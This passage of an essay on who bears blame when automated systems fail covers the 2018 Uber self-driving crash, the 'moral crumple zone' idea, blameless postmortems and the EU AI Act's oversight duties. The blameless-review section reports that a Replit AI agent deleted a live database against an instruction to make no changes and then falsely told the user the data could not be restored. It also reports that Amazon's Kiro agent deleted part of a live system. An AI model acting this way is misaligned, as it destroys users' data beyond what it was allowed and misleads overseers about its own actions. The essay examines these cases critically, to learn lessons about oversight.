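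The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When it recognised an imminent collision, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

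Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the trip, including much of the final approach. Her phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers later said that she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her.

The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their tendency to relax when the automation was working. The company recorded video of its operators but rarely checked it. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture, and also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

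In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez, the only person the state prosecuted, with negligent homicide. She first pleaded not guilty, then in July 2023 pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. People attribute the failure to whoever was nearest, even when that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts centred on the operators' mistakes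 and gave less attention to confusing instruments and automation.

In the Uber case, the company gave one operator a job that people are known to do badly, took away the colleague who might have kept her alert, and seldom looked at the recordings that would have shown her attention drifting. Punishing her did nothing about the braking delay. Uber's most useful changes included putting a second person back in the car and monitoring operators' attention as they drove.

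Uber's failures don't make Vasquez blameless. Watching the road was the central part of her job, and nobody made her stream a show. Those failures explain why her distraction was so dangerous and why nobody corrected it earlier, but she could still have avoided it. She and Uber can both be seriously at fault for the same death. Some operators would also have less reason to keep watching if they expected never to answer for anything they did. The stronger complaint about the prosecution is that the state charged an hourly worker and nobody who had designed her job.

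Elish's idea applies less well to most of the lawyers. A safety driver has to notice a rare failure within seconds after hours of uneventful driving, while a lawyer can usually look up every citation before filing, and can refuse to sign until they have done so. The idea fits better when someone else controls the conditions, as with a junior lawyer whose supervisor allows an hour for a brief. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Manasco also sanctioned a senior lawyer who had not required his team to verify its research, which put some of the responsibility on the person who decided how the work was done.

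A hospital that gives a doctor forty seconds to check each draft is closer to Uber's position than to a court's, because the hospital controls whether the doctor has time to open the record. Signing the draft still makes the doctor formally responsible for it.

### Blameless reviews in software engineering

Many software companies respond to failures with a blameless incident review, or blameless postmortem. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote about the practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), and Google described its own version in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016).

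The company decides in advance which failures require a review, such as lost data or an outage that customers notice. Once the service is working again, the engineers involved build a timeline from logs and messages. They say what they saw, what they expected to happen and why each action seemed sensible at the time. The group assumes that everyone meant well and acted on the information they had. It then looks for the conditions that made the mistake easy and the gaps that let it spread. The report lists specific changes, each with an owner, and the company circulates it so other teams can learn from it.

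Suppose an engineer approves AI-written code that deletes customer records. A blame-free review might find that the change was 2,000 lines long, that the tests didn't cover deletion, and that the engineer had nine other changes to approve that afternoon. It would not accept "the engineer should have been more careful" as a finding. Based on the review, the company could limit the size of AI-written changes and require a backup before any deletion.

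Several public incidents have involved AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only suggesting text. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Its messages also wrongly stated that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a postmortem. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode that let the agent plan but not act. These changes don't depend on users being more vigilant. Lemkin was a customer, so Replit never had to decide whether to discipline him.

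A case at Amazon is closer to the situation an employer faces. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system in December after engineers at Amazon's cloud business let it make changes. One cost-tracking service was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon called this user error, not AI error, because an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have had. Most of the company's remedies were changes to the system, including mandatory review by a colleague before changes to live services, even though "user error" sounds like the moral crumple zone. Amazon hasn't said publicly whether it disciplined anyone.

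Blameless reviews have advantages in software that they may lack elsewhere. An outage is easy to notice, unlike a wrong sentence in an approved letter. Software companies also keep detailed logs, which matter even more with an AI agent because its account of events can be false, as Lemkin found. And engineers can often undo the damage. A hospital could run the same kind of review after a doctor approved a harmful draft, but it might have no record of what the doctor looked at.

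Engineers widely believe that blameless reviews bring out more honest accounts. There seems to be no controlled comparison with companies that punish people for outages, and published reviews are a skewed sample because companies publish the ones that make them look thoughtful. A review called blameless can also still lead to punishment if a manager remembers the timeline when setting bonuses.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

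The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on companies and public bodies, not on the individual who checks the output. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

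Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employer that tells doctors to check such a system but gives them no time to do it would have trouble meeting that standard. Since February 2025, companies have also had a duty under a separate article to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, though the European Commission later proposed weakening that duty.

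The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The duties still won't cover many reviewers, since an ordinary drafting tool at a law firm, for instance, generally doesn't count as high-risk.

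A company that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets no penalty for an overseer who misses an error and has no rules on how the employer should respond. It requires training without specifying whether that includes planted errors, feedback on misses or protection for people who report their own. Under the Act, an employer could meet the training requirement and still dismiss a reviewer for a first mistake, although national employment law might prevent it.
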